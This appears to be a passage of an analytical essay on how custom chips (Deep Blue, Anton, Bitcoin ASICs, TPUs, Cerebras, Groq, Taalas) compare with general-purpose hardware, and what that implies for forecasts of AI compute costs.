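The smaller Galileo has almost the same peak arithmetic as the A100, so its extra speed comes from keeping the arithmetic units busy, mainly by handling data differently. A small processor in each section of the chip sends data to the sections that need it before they request it, one message can serve several sections, and a special circuit rearranges matrices on their way to the arithmetic units. According to *Defying Moore*, such changes halve the bandwidth the chip needs. Almost all of Galileo's gain comes from communication within the chip, whereas the TPU's custom design greatly increased the supply of arithmetic but did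 not improve memory to match.

The gains are also much smaller than the video encoder's, largely because the A100 already has special circuits for multiplying matrices. But the chips could differ more in price than in speed. By the article's estimates, a 7 nm wafer, the silicon disc that chips are cut from, costs 1.69 times as much as a 12 nm wafer. The A100 also has 1.69 times the area, so its silicon costs nearly three times as much. If the simulated speed is right, the smaller Galileo would do about seven times as much inference per dollar of silicon. That would move a forecast date 3 years earlier at the fast rate of hardware progress, or nearly 14 years earlier at the slow one. A buyer would save less, because memory, assembly and design also cost money.

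However, nobody has built Galileo. Davies and Sankaralingam estimated its speed by recording the operations that real programs carry out and feeding them to a software model of the chip. The A100's results come from real hardware, and the H100's from speedups that Nvidia had published. A finished chip is often slower than its model because of problems that the model left out. Davies and Sankaralingam argue that better software could make Galileo faster than they estimated, but they also chose its design after testing many versions on the same set of programs. Sankaralingam also has a professional interest in the result, because he founded SimpleMachines, a company that developed chip designs, in 2017, according to HiPEAC's *Karu Sankaralingam*.

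The claim that a 12 nm design can beat a 5 nm GPU is therefore plausible but unproven, and the margin is thin. The larger Galileo lost to the H100 at training BERT because the H100 can automatically switch to 8-bit numbers. Davies and Sankaralingam replied that Galileo could have the same feature, since it doesn't depend on newer transistors. They also compared one Galileo with one GPU, and each Galileo had less memory than the GPU it was compared with. Storing the 70 billion one-byte weights of Llama 3 70B would take five of the smaller Galileos but only two A100s, and the comparison leaves out the delays that links between the extra chips would add.

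## Machines built for chess, molecular simulation and Bitcoin

The records for chess, molecular simulation and Bitcoin mining cover more years than the comparisons for the TPU and Galileo, which do not show how long a custom machine stays ahead. In each field, one repeated computation was valuable enough for someone to build a machine for it, and ordinary computers then had years to catch up.

### Deep Blue

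In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Feng-hsiung Hsu, 1999) describes the 480 custom chips that did most of the machine's computing.

A chess program tries out moves, the replies to them, the replies to those and so on, and then scores the positions it reaches. Each of Hsu's chips did all of this in fixed circuits. It represented the board as an 8 × 8 grid of cells, one for each square, and found a capture like this:

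1. Every piece of the side to move sends signals along the lines on which it can attack.
2. The cells that receive a signal compare the pieces standing on them, and the grid selects the most valuable.
3. The selected cell sends signals back along every line from which a piece could attack it, and the grid selects the least valuable attacker.

The grid of circuits examined every possible capture to produce a single move. A program that checked the captures one instruction at a time would waste most of its computation, but the circuits worked in parallel, so the extra checks took no additional time. Other circuits scored each position on features such as the safety of the king.

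The chip used one watt and needed about ten clock cycles per position, so it searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose processor would need up to 40,000 instructions per position, which makes the chip equivalent to a processor running 100 billion instructions a second. In a talk, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, he gave a range of 25 to 100 billion.

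Deep Blue had 30 workstations, each controlling 16 chips. In a typical search 12 plies deep (a ply is one move by one player), software on the workstations handled the first eight plies and the chips handled the last four. Because the number of positions grows quickly with depth, the software handled fewer than 1% of them. A workstation only had to send a chip a position and wait for the result, so the chips needed little communication. Even so, Deep Blue averaged 200 million positions a second, a fifth of its peak. Hsu thought that better software could have made it two to four times as fast, but the team preferred to work on the machine's chess knowledge.

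By Hsu's figures, the whole Deep Blue machine was equivalent to a general-purpose computer running 2 to 8 trillion instructions a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Hans Moravec (1998) put the figure at 3 trillion for chess and only a billion for anything else. By his figures, the largest supercomputers of 1998 could also run a few trillion instructions a second, but they cost tens of millions of dollars.

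Ordinary PCs are the more useful baseline for a forecast of cheap hardware. In early 1997, a bug slowed one chess chip to between 7 and 14% of its normal speed. According to Hsu, the slowed chip was about as fast as the best commercial program on a PC with a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. At full speed, the chip was therefore 7 to 14 times as fast as the PC. The table shows when ordinary hardware would have caught up if it improved tenfold every four years.

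| Comparison | Deep Blue's lead in 1997 | Ordinary hardware catches up |
|---|---|---|
| One chess chip and a PC, in positions per second | 7 to 14 times | 2000 to 2002 |
| All of Deep Blue and a PC, in positions per second | 570 to 1,430 times | 2008 to 2010 |
| Deep Blue's speed at chess and at other tasks, by Moravec's estimate | 3,000 times | 2011 |

The measured speed advantage of a chess chip depends heavily on which PC program it is compared with. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a 1997 magazine article, gives 15,000 to 20,000 moves a second for Chessmaster 5000, a leading program of the time. A single Deep Blue chip was 100 to 170 times as fast as that.

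Search speed is also an imperfect measure of how well a machine plays. The slowed chip won all ten games against two of the top PC programs, although it searched no faster than they did. Its circuits could check features of a position that software would have taken too long to check. Hsu cautioned, however, that the chips also repeatedly exploited serious weaknesses in the PC programs.

PC chess programs then improved faster than PC hardware. While preparing for a match against the program Fritz, planned for 2001, the grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik went through Deep Blue's 1997 games with Fritz running on his laptop. He was shocked that Fritz played better than Deep Blue had. That is one player's judgement of six games, but if he was right, better software let PCs catch up at least seven years earlier than the date in the second row of the table. A custom chip's lead can therefore be shorter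 than you would expect from its speedup, because general-purpose computers can run better algorithms as soon as someone writes them.

Deep Blue's chip was also slower than it could have been. It used an old 0.6-micron (600 nm) process, and Hsu prioritized broad chess knowledge over speed. He calculated that a new design on a 0.35-micron process could search about 30 million positions a second. That would have been roughly 90 to 210 times as fast as the 1997 PC, a lead of eight or nine years instead of three to five. He planned to sell a new chip for desktop computers and hoped that a computer using it could beat the world champion as early as 2000.

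### Anton

Molecular dynamics simulates how proteins and other molecules move. The program calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance and repeats the process. Each step depends on the one before, so a larger computer can shorten a long simulation only by completing each step faster.

D. E. Shaw Research designed a series of supercomputers called Anton for this one task. The first could simulate more than 15 microseconds of molecular motion per day, roughly a hundred times as much as the best software on general-purpose supercomputers. At Anton's rate, simulating one millisecond takes about two months. *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton* (2009) reports that the machine made simulations of that length possible for the first time.

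Unlike Deep Blue, Anton had successors. Shaw and Moraes (2021) reported in *Anton 3* that the third machine was about ten times as fast as the second, from 2014, and more than a hundred times as fast as any other supercomputer then available. Lecture slides by Alan Sussman give its speed as up to hundreds of microseconds a day. If other supercomputers were a hundred times slower, they simulated less than ten microseconds a day and had not caught up with the first Anton after twelve years. A hundredfold lead would have lasted only eight years if ordinary hardware had improved at the fast rate. The comparison is rough because speed depends on the size of the molecule, and the highest figures usually come from small ones.

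These figures also measure the speed of a single simulation, whereas s in the forecasting formula is a gain per dollar. A project that needs many separate simulations can run them side by side on cheaper machines. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Molecular Dynamics Performance Guide* (2022) lists a test in which three Nvidia A100 GPUs simulated 62.5 nanoseconds a day, thousands of times less than Anton 3. But three GPUs cost far less than a supercomputer, and the simulated molecules may have differed greatly in size. Sussman's slides mention a claim that Anton 3 is more than ten times as energy-efficient at this work. That figure may indicate its cost advantage better than the hundredfold gain in speed does.

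### Anton's network

The processors in Anton have to exchange data about the atoms during every step, so a step cannot be shorter than the delay in the network. Shaw's engineers therefore customised the network as well as the arithmetic. In *Exploiting 162-nanosecond end-to-end communication latency on Anton* (2010), Dror, Grossman and colleagues described how they reduced the time for a message between two processors, including the work of sending and receiving it, to as little as 162 ns.

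Rumble, Ongaro and colleagues report in *It's Time for Low Latency* that a simple request and its reply took 300 to 500 microseconds in data centres of about that time. Two of Anton's fastest messages, one each way, take about a third of a microsecond, roughly a thousand times less. Distance explains little of the difference, because 100 metres of optical cable adds only about one microsecond to the round trip. Switches, network adapters and software must cause most of the delay, and a custom design can avoid much of this delay.

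A data centre is a weak baseline because its network has to carry every kind of traffic. Anton's designers also compared Anton with the next-fastest machine for molecular dynamics. They reported that the communication delaying each step took less than 3% as long on Anton. Without such a reduction, they said, Anton would have been only modestly faster than other highly parallel machines.

This is the clearest evidence so far that custom hardware can speed up communication considerably. If Anton was a hundred times as fast overall and its communication was exactly 33 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that its computation was more than a hundred times as fast. Communication would then have sped up less than computation, as AI Impacts expected, but perhaps only several times less. The designers gave 33-fold as a minimum, so the difference could be smaller still.

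Ordinary hardware can also take longer to match a gain in latency than an equal gain in arithmetic. According to Rumble and colleagues, the bandwidth of commodity networks rose more than 3,000-fold in 30 years, but their latency fell only about 30-fold. At that pace, ordinary networks would need 31 years to match a 33-fold improvement in latency, while arithmetic that improves tenfold every four years would match a 33-fold gain in six. This may partly explain why Anton stayed ahead for so long.

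Commodity latency could improve faster than that, though. *Aquila* (2022) describes an experimental Google data-centre network that connects hundreds of machines and lets one read or write another's memory in under 10 microseconds. That is at least 30 times faster than the requests that Rumble and colleagues described, although reading memory directly skips some of the software that ordinary requests pass through. Anton's fastest round trip is still up to 30 times shorter than Aquila's. Google also used a custom chip for Aquila, so "general-purpose" data centres may come to include specialised communication hardware.

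Latency as low as Anton's would probably make little difference to a machine that only had to match the speed of a human brain. Moravec noted that a neuron can produce up to 1,000 finely timed pulses a second, which leaves about a millisecond between pulses. A network with a delay of 10 microseconds could complete 100 successive exchanges in that time. Anton's low latency would matter more to a machine that had to run much faster than a brain.

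### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a public record, and the winner receives new bitcoins. To enter, a miner does the following:

1. It assembles 80 bytes of data. These include a summary of the new transactions, a summary of the previous block and a 32-bit number that the miner can choose freely.
2. It puts the data through SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit number, and then puts the result through SHA-256 again.
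3. If the final number is below a target that applies to all miners, the miner publishes its block and wins. Otherwise it changes the 32-bit number and tries again.

No known method predicts which input will win, so miners make as many attempts, or hashes, as they can. In October 2013, about one attempt in 2^60 succeeded, according to *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (Courtois, Grajek and Naik, 2013).

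Mining needs almost no communication. A chip can generate all of the roughly 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit number itself, so it can make over 50 million hashes for each byte of input it receives. Each hash takes well over a hundred rounds of arithmetic and logic. By comparison, about 1,350 operations per byte were enough to keep Google's first TPU busy. A mining chip also stores only the input and its intermediate results, and it doesn't need results from other chips. Making the chip larger or adding more chips raises the speed in proportion. Bitcoin mining is therefore close to the best possible case for custom computation.

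Courtois and colleagues collected these figures for the energy that mining used from 2009 to 2013:

| Hardware | Energy per billion hashes (joules) | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Intel i5 CPU | 4,000 | |
| Radeon 7790 GPU | 210 | 19-fold |
| ModMiner Quad FPGA | 50 | 4-fold |
| ASIC from the Swiss company Bitmine | 0.35 | 143-fold |

The overall gain is about 11,000-fold in less than five years. If the efficiency of ordinary hardware improved tenfold every four years, CPUs would take until about 2029 to match this 2013 ASIC, and GPUs until about 2024. If it improved tenfold every sixteen years, CPUs would take until the late 2070s.

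The last row is the weakest evidence in the table, because it comes from an advertisement for a machine Bitmine had not yet shipped. If Bitmine's estimate was as optimistic as that of Butterfly Labs, whose chips used four to eight times as much power as expected, the gain over the CPU was 1,400 to 2,900 times.

ASICs later improved. Projections by Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall*, imply that the best miners in their data used about 0.06 joules per billion hashes. They expected 5 nm to be the last manufacturing generation and projected that mining chips at 5 nm would reach a limit of 0.012 to 0.041 joules per billion hashes. A miner built in 2026 could use 3 nm technology, so that limit may not apply to it.

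### How much of the gain came from better design

Fuchs and Wentzlaff wanted to know how much of an improvement in custom chips comes from the designers and how much from the factory. They defined a measure called chip specialisation return (CSR):

CSR = gain in performance / gain expected from the chip's physical properties

The physical properties include the number of transistors, their speed and the power available. In a post for SIGARCH, a society for computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff gave the example of a new accelerator with twice the FLOPS of its rival but four times as many transistors. Its CSR relative to the rival is 2 / 4 = 0.5, so by this measure its designers used their transistors half as well.

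To estimate the denominator, they built a model from the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The model uses a chip's area and manufacturing generation to predict how many transistors it contains. It also predicts how many of them can run at once within the chip's power limit.

They then applied the model to Bitcoin ASICs, measuring performance in hashes per second per square millimetre. Performance rose 510-fold between the first ASICs, made on a 130 nm process, and those of 2016, made at 16 nm. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and CSR for a factor of 1.7. CSR did not improve in the last two years of the data.

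The same chips were about 600,000 times as fast per square millimetre as an early CPU miner, an AMD Athlon 64. The gain between ASICs was about 600-fold, so the slowest ASIC was already about 1,000 times as fast as the CPU. If the two had similar transistors, switching to a fixed circuit made mining about 1,000 times as fast, better manufacturing gave a further 300-fold gain, and further design work gave a small one.

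A forecaster who used the full 600,000 as s would move the date 23 years earlier at the fast rate of hardware progress. The jump and the later design work would together move it about 13 years earlier. General-purpose chips also benefit from better manufacturing, so the gain from manufacturing belongs in R.

But mining chips improved faster than usual in the years after the jump. They went from 110 nm to 28 nm in 15 months, much less time than the industry had taken to develop those generations. The early designers had used old technology, and they moved to newer factories as mining became more profitable. A trend fitted to the first four years of ASICs would have shown a tenfold improvement every year and a half. That pace could not last, because once the chips reached the newest generation, they could improve only as fast as manufacturing technology did.

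Fuchs and Wentzlaff found a similar pattern in other established uses of special hardware:

| Chips | Total gain in performance | Gain in CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin ASICs | 510-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Video-decoding ASICs | up to 64-fold | none for the fastest chips |
| GPUs running games | 13- to 16-fold | 1.0- to 1.6-fold |
| FPGAs running the image-recognition network AlexNet | 24-fold | up to 6-fold |

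Their explanation is that there are only so many ways to arrange a fixed computation on a chip, and designers cannot make the same improvement twice. A stable, well-understood task that is easy to do in parallel is the most attractive for a custom chip, but for the same reasons it leaves little to improve after the first good design. ASICBoost, the only major algorithmic improvement they mention for Bitcoin ASICs, gave a one-time gain of 20%.

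AlexNet, the case closest to AI, is the exception. Researchers were still finding better ways to run such networks, including a mathematical transformation that reduces the computation needed for small image filters. Most of the improvement in CSR came within a few years and with little change in manufacturing. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected these gains to level off too as the field matured. In a young field, though, the "one-time jump" could be several jumps over some years, so a forecaster who measured s from the first custom chip would underestimate it.

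The exact split is uncertain. Makers of special chips often do not publish transistor counts, so Fuchs and Wentzlaff had to estimate them, and some of their mining data came from online forums. They also wrote that specialisation is "almost impossible to quantify" directly, so they calculated it as whatever the physical model leaves unexplained. Any error in the model therefore becomes an error in CSR. If the model overestimated the benefit of newer transistors by a factor of two, the true gain in CSR for Bitcoin would be 3.4 instead of 1.7.

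The definition also attributes all the gains from larger numbers of transistors to manufacturing. A mining chip can use almost every extra transistor to compute more hashes because its designers chose a simple circuit that they can copy thousands of times. A CPU gains much less from extra transistors when it runs a program that cannot be split up. Some of the 307-fold gain therefore depended on specialisation, even though the designers did nothing new, and the same manufacturing improvement might have widened a custom chip's lead over a CPU.

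The physical model has no term for the speed of a chip's connection to outside memory. That hardly affects Bitcoin, but on a task that waits for data, faster memory would show up in CSR as better chip design. Fuchs and Wentzlaff suggested new types of memory, and closer connections between chips in one package, as ways to keep improving chips after transistors stop improving.

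## Chips built for AI

In 2012, a GPU was a graphics chip that happened to suit neural networks. Nvidia has since added many circuits for AI, so a forecast that starts from the price of a 2026 GPU already includes a large gain from custom arithmetic circuits. The more specialised chips that compete with GPUs now differ from them mainly in how they store and move data.

### How GPUs became partly custom

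Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, charted the peak speed at which Nvidia's chips run neural networks. It rose from 3.94 trillion operations a second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100, mainly through these changes:

1. The P100 could work with 16-bit numbers and reached 21 trillion.
2. The V100 had tensor cores, units that multiply two small matrices of 16-bit numbers in response to one instruction. It reached 125 trillion.
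3. The Quadro 8000's tensor cores also accepted 8-bit integers, which took it to 261 trillion.
4. The A100 could skip half of the multiplications if two of every four weights were zero. It reached 1,248 trillion.
5. The H100 added 8-bit floating-point numbers and reached 4,000 trillion.

The B200 then added 4-bit numbers and reached 20,000 trillion, as Dally (2024) reported in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*. In both talks he divided the gain since 2012 into factors:

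| Source of the gain | Ten years, to the H100 | Twelve years, to the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Twice as much silicon per GPU | | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

This breakdown is Nvidia's own. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, Merritt (2023) credits Dally's research team with helping to deliver the thousandfold gain. The factors are also round numbers that multiply to a known total, so they look more like a way of dividing up that total than like separate measurements.

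Dally credits manufacturing with a factor of only 2.5 for the move from 28 nm to 5 nm, while Davies and Sankaralingam's model gave 14.5 for a similar move, from 12 nm to 3 nm. Dally probably attributes the gains from extra transistors to the matrix instructions, whereas Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed such gains to manufacturing. By Dally's breakdown, everything except manufacturing made the chips 400 times as fast. A 2012 forecast that assumed only manufacturing would improve would have been 10 years too late at the fast rate of progress and 42 years too late at the slow one. If manufacturing deserves a factor of 14.5, the rest of the gain falls to about 69-fold and the errors fall to 7 and 29 years.

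Peak speed also overstates what a buyer gets. Skipping zeros helps only if someone has first removed half of a network's weights in the right pattern. Dally put the twelve-year gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the gain in speed, so a B200 must use about four times as much power as a K20X. Some measured gains also come from software rather than chips. In a standard set of training tests, better software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast as in its first results.

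Nvidia cannot keep speeding up its chips for long by shortening the numbers they use. By Dally's figures, going from 32 bits to 8 made the chips 16 times as fast, but going from 8 to 4 only doubled their speed, and a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more. For now, Nvidia still favours short formats. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, Nvidia's 2026 GPU, Rubin, is roughly 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation at 4 and 8 bits, but only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits. The growth rate R in a forecast therefore depends on how much precision human-level AI will need.

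### Arithmetic against bandwidth

The table below compares the growth in arithmetic with the growth in memory bandwidth. It leaves out the doubling for skipped zeros. The K80 is an early GPU without matrix units, which Google compared with its first TPU. The H100 and B200 figures are Dally's. Rubin's arithmetic figure is derived from SemiAnalysis's ratio, and its bandwidth comes from CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data Center Racks*.

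| GPU | Shortest number format used here | Peak arithmetic (TFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | FLOPs per byte needed to stay busy | Numbers read per second (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 (one of two chips) | 32-bit | 2.8 | 0.16 | 18 | 0.04 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 2,000 | 3.4 | 590 | 3.4 |
| B200 | 4-bit | 10,000 | 8 | 1,250 | 16 |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 35,000 | 22 | 1,600 | 44 |

From the K80 to Rubin, arithmetic became 12,500 times as fast, while memory bandwidth in bytes per second grew 138-fold, so arithmetic gained 91 times as much. But the comparison in bytes misses that shorter numbers also take less time to move. A 4-bit number takes up an eighth of the space of a 32-bit one, so Rubin's memory can deliver 1,100 times as many 4-bit numbers per second as the K80's can deliver 32-bit numbers. Measured in numbers per second, arithmetic gained only 11 times as much as bandwidth.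 Shorter number formats are therefore a kind of customisation that speeds up communication as well as arithmetic.

Ma and Patterson compared Nvidia GPUs at a fixed precision. Between 2012 and 2022, 64-bit arithmetic became 80 times as fast and bandwidth grew 17-fold, so arithmetic improved by less than five times as much as bandwidth. Most of the larger gap in the table therefore comes from the short formats and matrix units that Nvidia added for AI. This fits AI Impacts' expectation that custom hardware would bring a large gain in computation and a smaller one in communication. However, better manufacturing and stacked memory contributed to both columns, so the comparison does not cleanly test that expectation.

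### Why models now wait for data

Ma and Patterson, both at Google, argued in January 2026 that memory and the delay between chips, rather than arithmetic, had become the main limits on language models that are writing text. The roofline rule already implies this for a single user. Their further point is that most recent changes to the models add to the load on memory:

- A "mixture of experts" contains many sub-networks, 256 in DeepSeek V3, and uses only a few of them for each token. This keeps the arithmetic low, but the machine has to store every expert, and chips have to send data to whichever chip holds the right one.
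- A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps before its answer, which lengthens the cache of earlier results.
- Longer documents, and systems that look up extra material for each question, lengthen the cache as well.

Diffusion is the exception on their list because it needs more arithmetic but not more memory. If text diffusion replaced the current method, the bottleneck could move back to computation.

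Designers concentrated on bandwidth because chips that train a model send each other large blocks of data. The delay between chips now matters more because chips that generate text send small messages very often, and each message is delayed by roughly the same amount however little data it contains.

Ma and Patterson argue from how the models work and how hardware has developed, without new measurements, and their argument covers only part of what an AI system does. They agree that arithmetic is often the limit when a model is training or reading a prompt. Communication should therefore get more weight in a forecast of the cost of running AI workers than in a forecast of the cost of training them.

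One of Ma and Patterson's proposals, high-bandwidth flash, would suit a machine modelled on the brain. It is an idea from the memory maker SanDisk, and it stacks flash chips in the way HBM stacks DRAM. They estimate that a stack would hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for the newest HBM, at the same bandwidth. At one byte per synapse, 350 to 625 flash stacks could store a human brain's synapses, compared with 3,750 to 6,700 HBM stacks. Flash is slow to respond, taking microseconds, and delivers 4,096 bytes at a time. Many programs would waste most of each read, but the average neuron has 2,000 to 4,000 synapses, so one read would fetch about one neuron's worth. The main drawback is that flash wears out with repeated writing, and a machine that learned as a brain does would have to keep rewriting its synapses.

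### Google's chips and the cost of a token

Google's seventh TPU, Ironwood, is the first that outside customers can buy as well as rent. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) of SemiAnalysis published what they described as the first independent tests of its inference speed. They ran Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion weights, using 8-bit numbers on every chip. Costs are SemiAnalysis's estimates of what a large buyer would pay to own and run the hardware.

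| | Ironwood | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Tokens per second per chip at 20 tokens per second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Tokens per dollar at that slower speed, relative to Ironwood | 1 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

Ironwood beat the B200 by a factor of 1.2 at the higher speed and 1.5 at the lower one. A factor of 1.5 would move a forecast date about eight months earlier if hardware improves tenfold every four years, and less than three years earlier if a tenfold improvement takes sixteen years. At most speeds Ironwood was slower than the GPUs and won only because it was cheaper, so some of its advantage may come from Google's pricing rather than its circuits.

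The test conditions also favored Ironwood. It has no 4-bit arithmetic, and Ibarra and colleagues say that GPUs remain ahead when they use 4-bit numbers, though this reduces quality somewhat. A GPU system can also use separate chips to process prompts and generate answers. When Ibarra and colleagues used this method on the GB300 but not on Ironwood, the GB300 performed about 30% better per dollar at medium response times. They expect Google's software to close that gap but had not yet tested this.

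An earlier comparison had the opposite result. Aigazine reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, found that running Llama 3.3 70B at 30 tokens per second cost $1.06 per million tokens on an H100 and $5.13 on Google's TPU v6e. Those figures use rental prices, which include the cloud company's profit, and the v6e is Google's previous TPU. Together, the two tests show that prices and software can affect the result more than the difference in chip design does.

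For training, the evidence is weaker. Ibarra and colleagues say that Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, has committed to more than a million TPUs and uses them mainly for training. This suggests the price is competitive, but a purchase on that scale may also reflect discounts or a shortage of GPUs. The factor of 1.2 to 1.5 is evidence about only one company's chip, because they did not test Amazon's Trainium or the chips of Microsoft and OpenAI. Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business has also signed a deal with Cerebras, a maker of very large chips.

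Any such lead is also temporary. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that early samples of Rubin gave five times the performance per dollar of the previous generation on DeepSeek R1. If this holds for other models, one new generation of GPUs will more than cancel Ironwood's advantage.

### One chip for training and another for answers

In 2026 Google announced separate chips for training and inference. NAND Research lists their specifications:

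| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic (petaFLOPS) | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| Stacked memory (gigabytes) | 216 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| SRAM on the chip (megabytes) | 128 | 384 |
| FLOPs per byte needed to stay busy | 1,930 | 1,170 |

The inference chip can do less arithmetic than the training chip but has more of everything that supplies data. According to Tom's Hardware, the training chip has 11.5% less memory bandwidth than Ironwood, apparently because slower memory is cheaper and easier to manufacture.

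Google also customised the 8i's network. A message crosses at most 7 links to reach any other chip, compared with 16 in the grid-like network of earlier TPUs. A special circuit beside the network connection combines the chips' results. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that this saves the time needed to carry the data to the main arithmetic units and avoids going through stacked memory. Vahdat says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the circuit cuts delays on the chip by up to a factor of five.

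These changes make communication faster without reducing capacity, but the gains are about two to five times, far less than the 400-fold gain that Dally attributes to everything except manufacturing. Google claims that the 8i gives 80% more performance per dollar than its predecessor. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* says this figure is for quick replies from large mixture-of-experts models, the case Google designed the chip for. Google was still listing both chips as "coming soon".

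### Speed for one user

A GPU produces tokens most cheaply when it serves many people at once, because each read of the weights produces a token for all of them. Serving fewer people makes each answer faster but each token more expensive. In one configuration described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, speeding up each user's text from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200, which would make each token cost about 30 times as much. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* shows the cost per million tokens on one GPU system rising from $0.01 with about 192 simultaneous requests to $0.12 with about six.

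This makes it easy to overstate a custom chip's advantage. A chip that is ten times as fast as a GPU for one user may be no cheaper per token when the GPU is fully loaded. AI Impacts asked when a machine would match a person at the same hourly cost, so cost matters more here than extreme speed.

Cerebras builds its chips for speed. It makes a single chip, 57 times the size of an H100, from a silicon wafer that would normally be cut into many. According to SemiAnalysis, the chip has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, with a total bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second, more than 2,600 times the B200's. Weights stored on the chip do not have to come from DRAM, and data moves only a short distance from one core to the next. When the service opened in 2024, Cerebras advertised 1,800 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 8B and 450 for the 70-billion-weight version. The programmer Simon Willison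 got 1,833 in the public demonstration (Willison 2024, *28th August 2024*).

That speed is a tiny fraction of what the memory allows. At two bytes per weight, the 8B model occupies 16 gigabytes, and a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second could supply those weights 1.3 million times a second. Most of the difference probably arises because a token has to pass through the model's layers in order, so most of the chip isn't working on any one user's request at a given moment, and because each step adds some delay. Bandwidth gains of this size are therefore a poor predictor of the speed of a single answer.

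Groq, a start-up, also kept weights in SRAM. Its software schedules every movement of data in advance, even between chips, so the hardware doesn't have to do this as it runs. But each chip held very little data, and More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) says this limit made Groq's output per watt unworkable for most large installations. Nvidia made a deal for the technology, for $20 billion according to 3DTested, and had the resulting system, Groq 3 LPX, in full production by August 2026.

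Each Groq 3 chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia, and a rack contains 256 of them. A Rubin GPU has 576 times the memory capacity of a Groq 3 chip and about a seventh of the bandwidth. Nvidia uses the two together. Counterpoint Research explains that Rubin GPUs read the prompt and handle attention, the part of the model that uses the cache of earlier text, while Groq chips do other work. The growing cache can then stay in the GPU's large memory.

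Nvidia reports that Artificial Analysis measured a median speed of 3,431 tokens a second for Groq 3 LPX running Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, with 100,000 tokens of earlier text. Nvidia says this is four times the speed of the nearest alternative. At one byte per weight, storing the model takes at least 62 Groq chips, and storing a model with a trillion weights takes eight racks.

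Nvidia also claims that, for models with a trillion weights, Groq racks paired with Rubin GPUs do 35 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation of GPUs, at a target price of $45 per million tokens. Because GPU output falls so steeply as each user's speed rises, a comparison at a high speed would produce a large ratio even if the same GPUs were efficient at lower speeds. So it would be a mistake to use 35 as s for AI workers that can wait for their answers.

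### How much of the speed comes from software

A GPU usually generates each token by running thousands of small programs in turn, and starting and stopping them takes time. The TileRT software instead compiles the whole model into one program that stays on the GPU and moves data while it calculates. SemiAnalysis tested it on eight B200 GPUs with GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights, at 8-bit precision. TileRT reached 494 tokens a second for one user, 3.6 times the best result with ordinary software at that precision.

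Part of a custom chip's apparent advantage over a GPU is therefore due to overhead from the GPU's usual software. Even with TileRT, the GPUs reached at most a third of the speed their memory bandwidth would allow. SemiAnalysis attributes the remaining gap in such systems to latency, and says that GPU memory's bandwidth has doubled or tripled with each generation while its latency has not improved.

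TileRT has drawbacks like those of custom hardware. It served only one request at a time on the eight GPUs, and engineers have to adapt it to each new model design. But an owner can switch the GPUs back to ordinary work when demand changes. A company that bought too many special chips for fast answers would have to leave some idle, which would raise the real cost of its tokens.

### Weights fixed in the circuit

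Taalas, another start-up, removes the need to fetch weights. Its first chip, HC1, has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits, so it can run only that model. Citing the company's own figures, Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* reports 17,000 tokens a second for one user, and claims that the system costs a twentieth as much to build as current hardware and uses a tenth of the power. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, whose author has worked for Taalas as a contractor, gives about 2,000 tokens a second for Cerebras and 600 for Groq on the same model.

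HC1 has to apply about 136 trillion weights a second to produce 17,000 tokens a second. A B200 can read at most 16 trillion weights a second from memory, even at 4 bits each. HC1, which uses no external memory, therefore applies weights at least 8.5 times as fast as a B200 could for one user. Part of the gain comes from lower precision. The chip stores most weights in 3 or 6 bits, which Bajic and The Kaitchup acknowledge makes the model's answers worse. Bajic says the next generation will use a standard 4-bit format.

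| Hardware | Model | Memory for the weights | Tokens per second for one user | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B200 GPUs with TileRT | GLM-5, 744 billion weights | 1,536 GB of HBM | 494 | SemiAnalysis |
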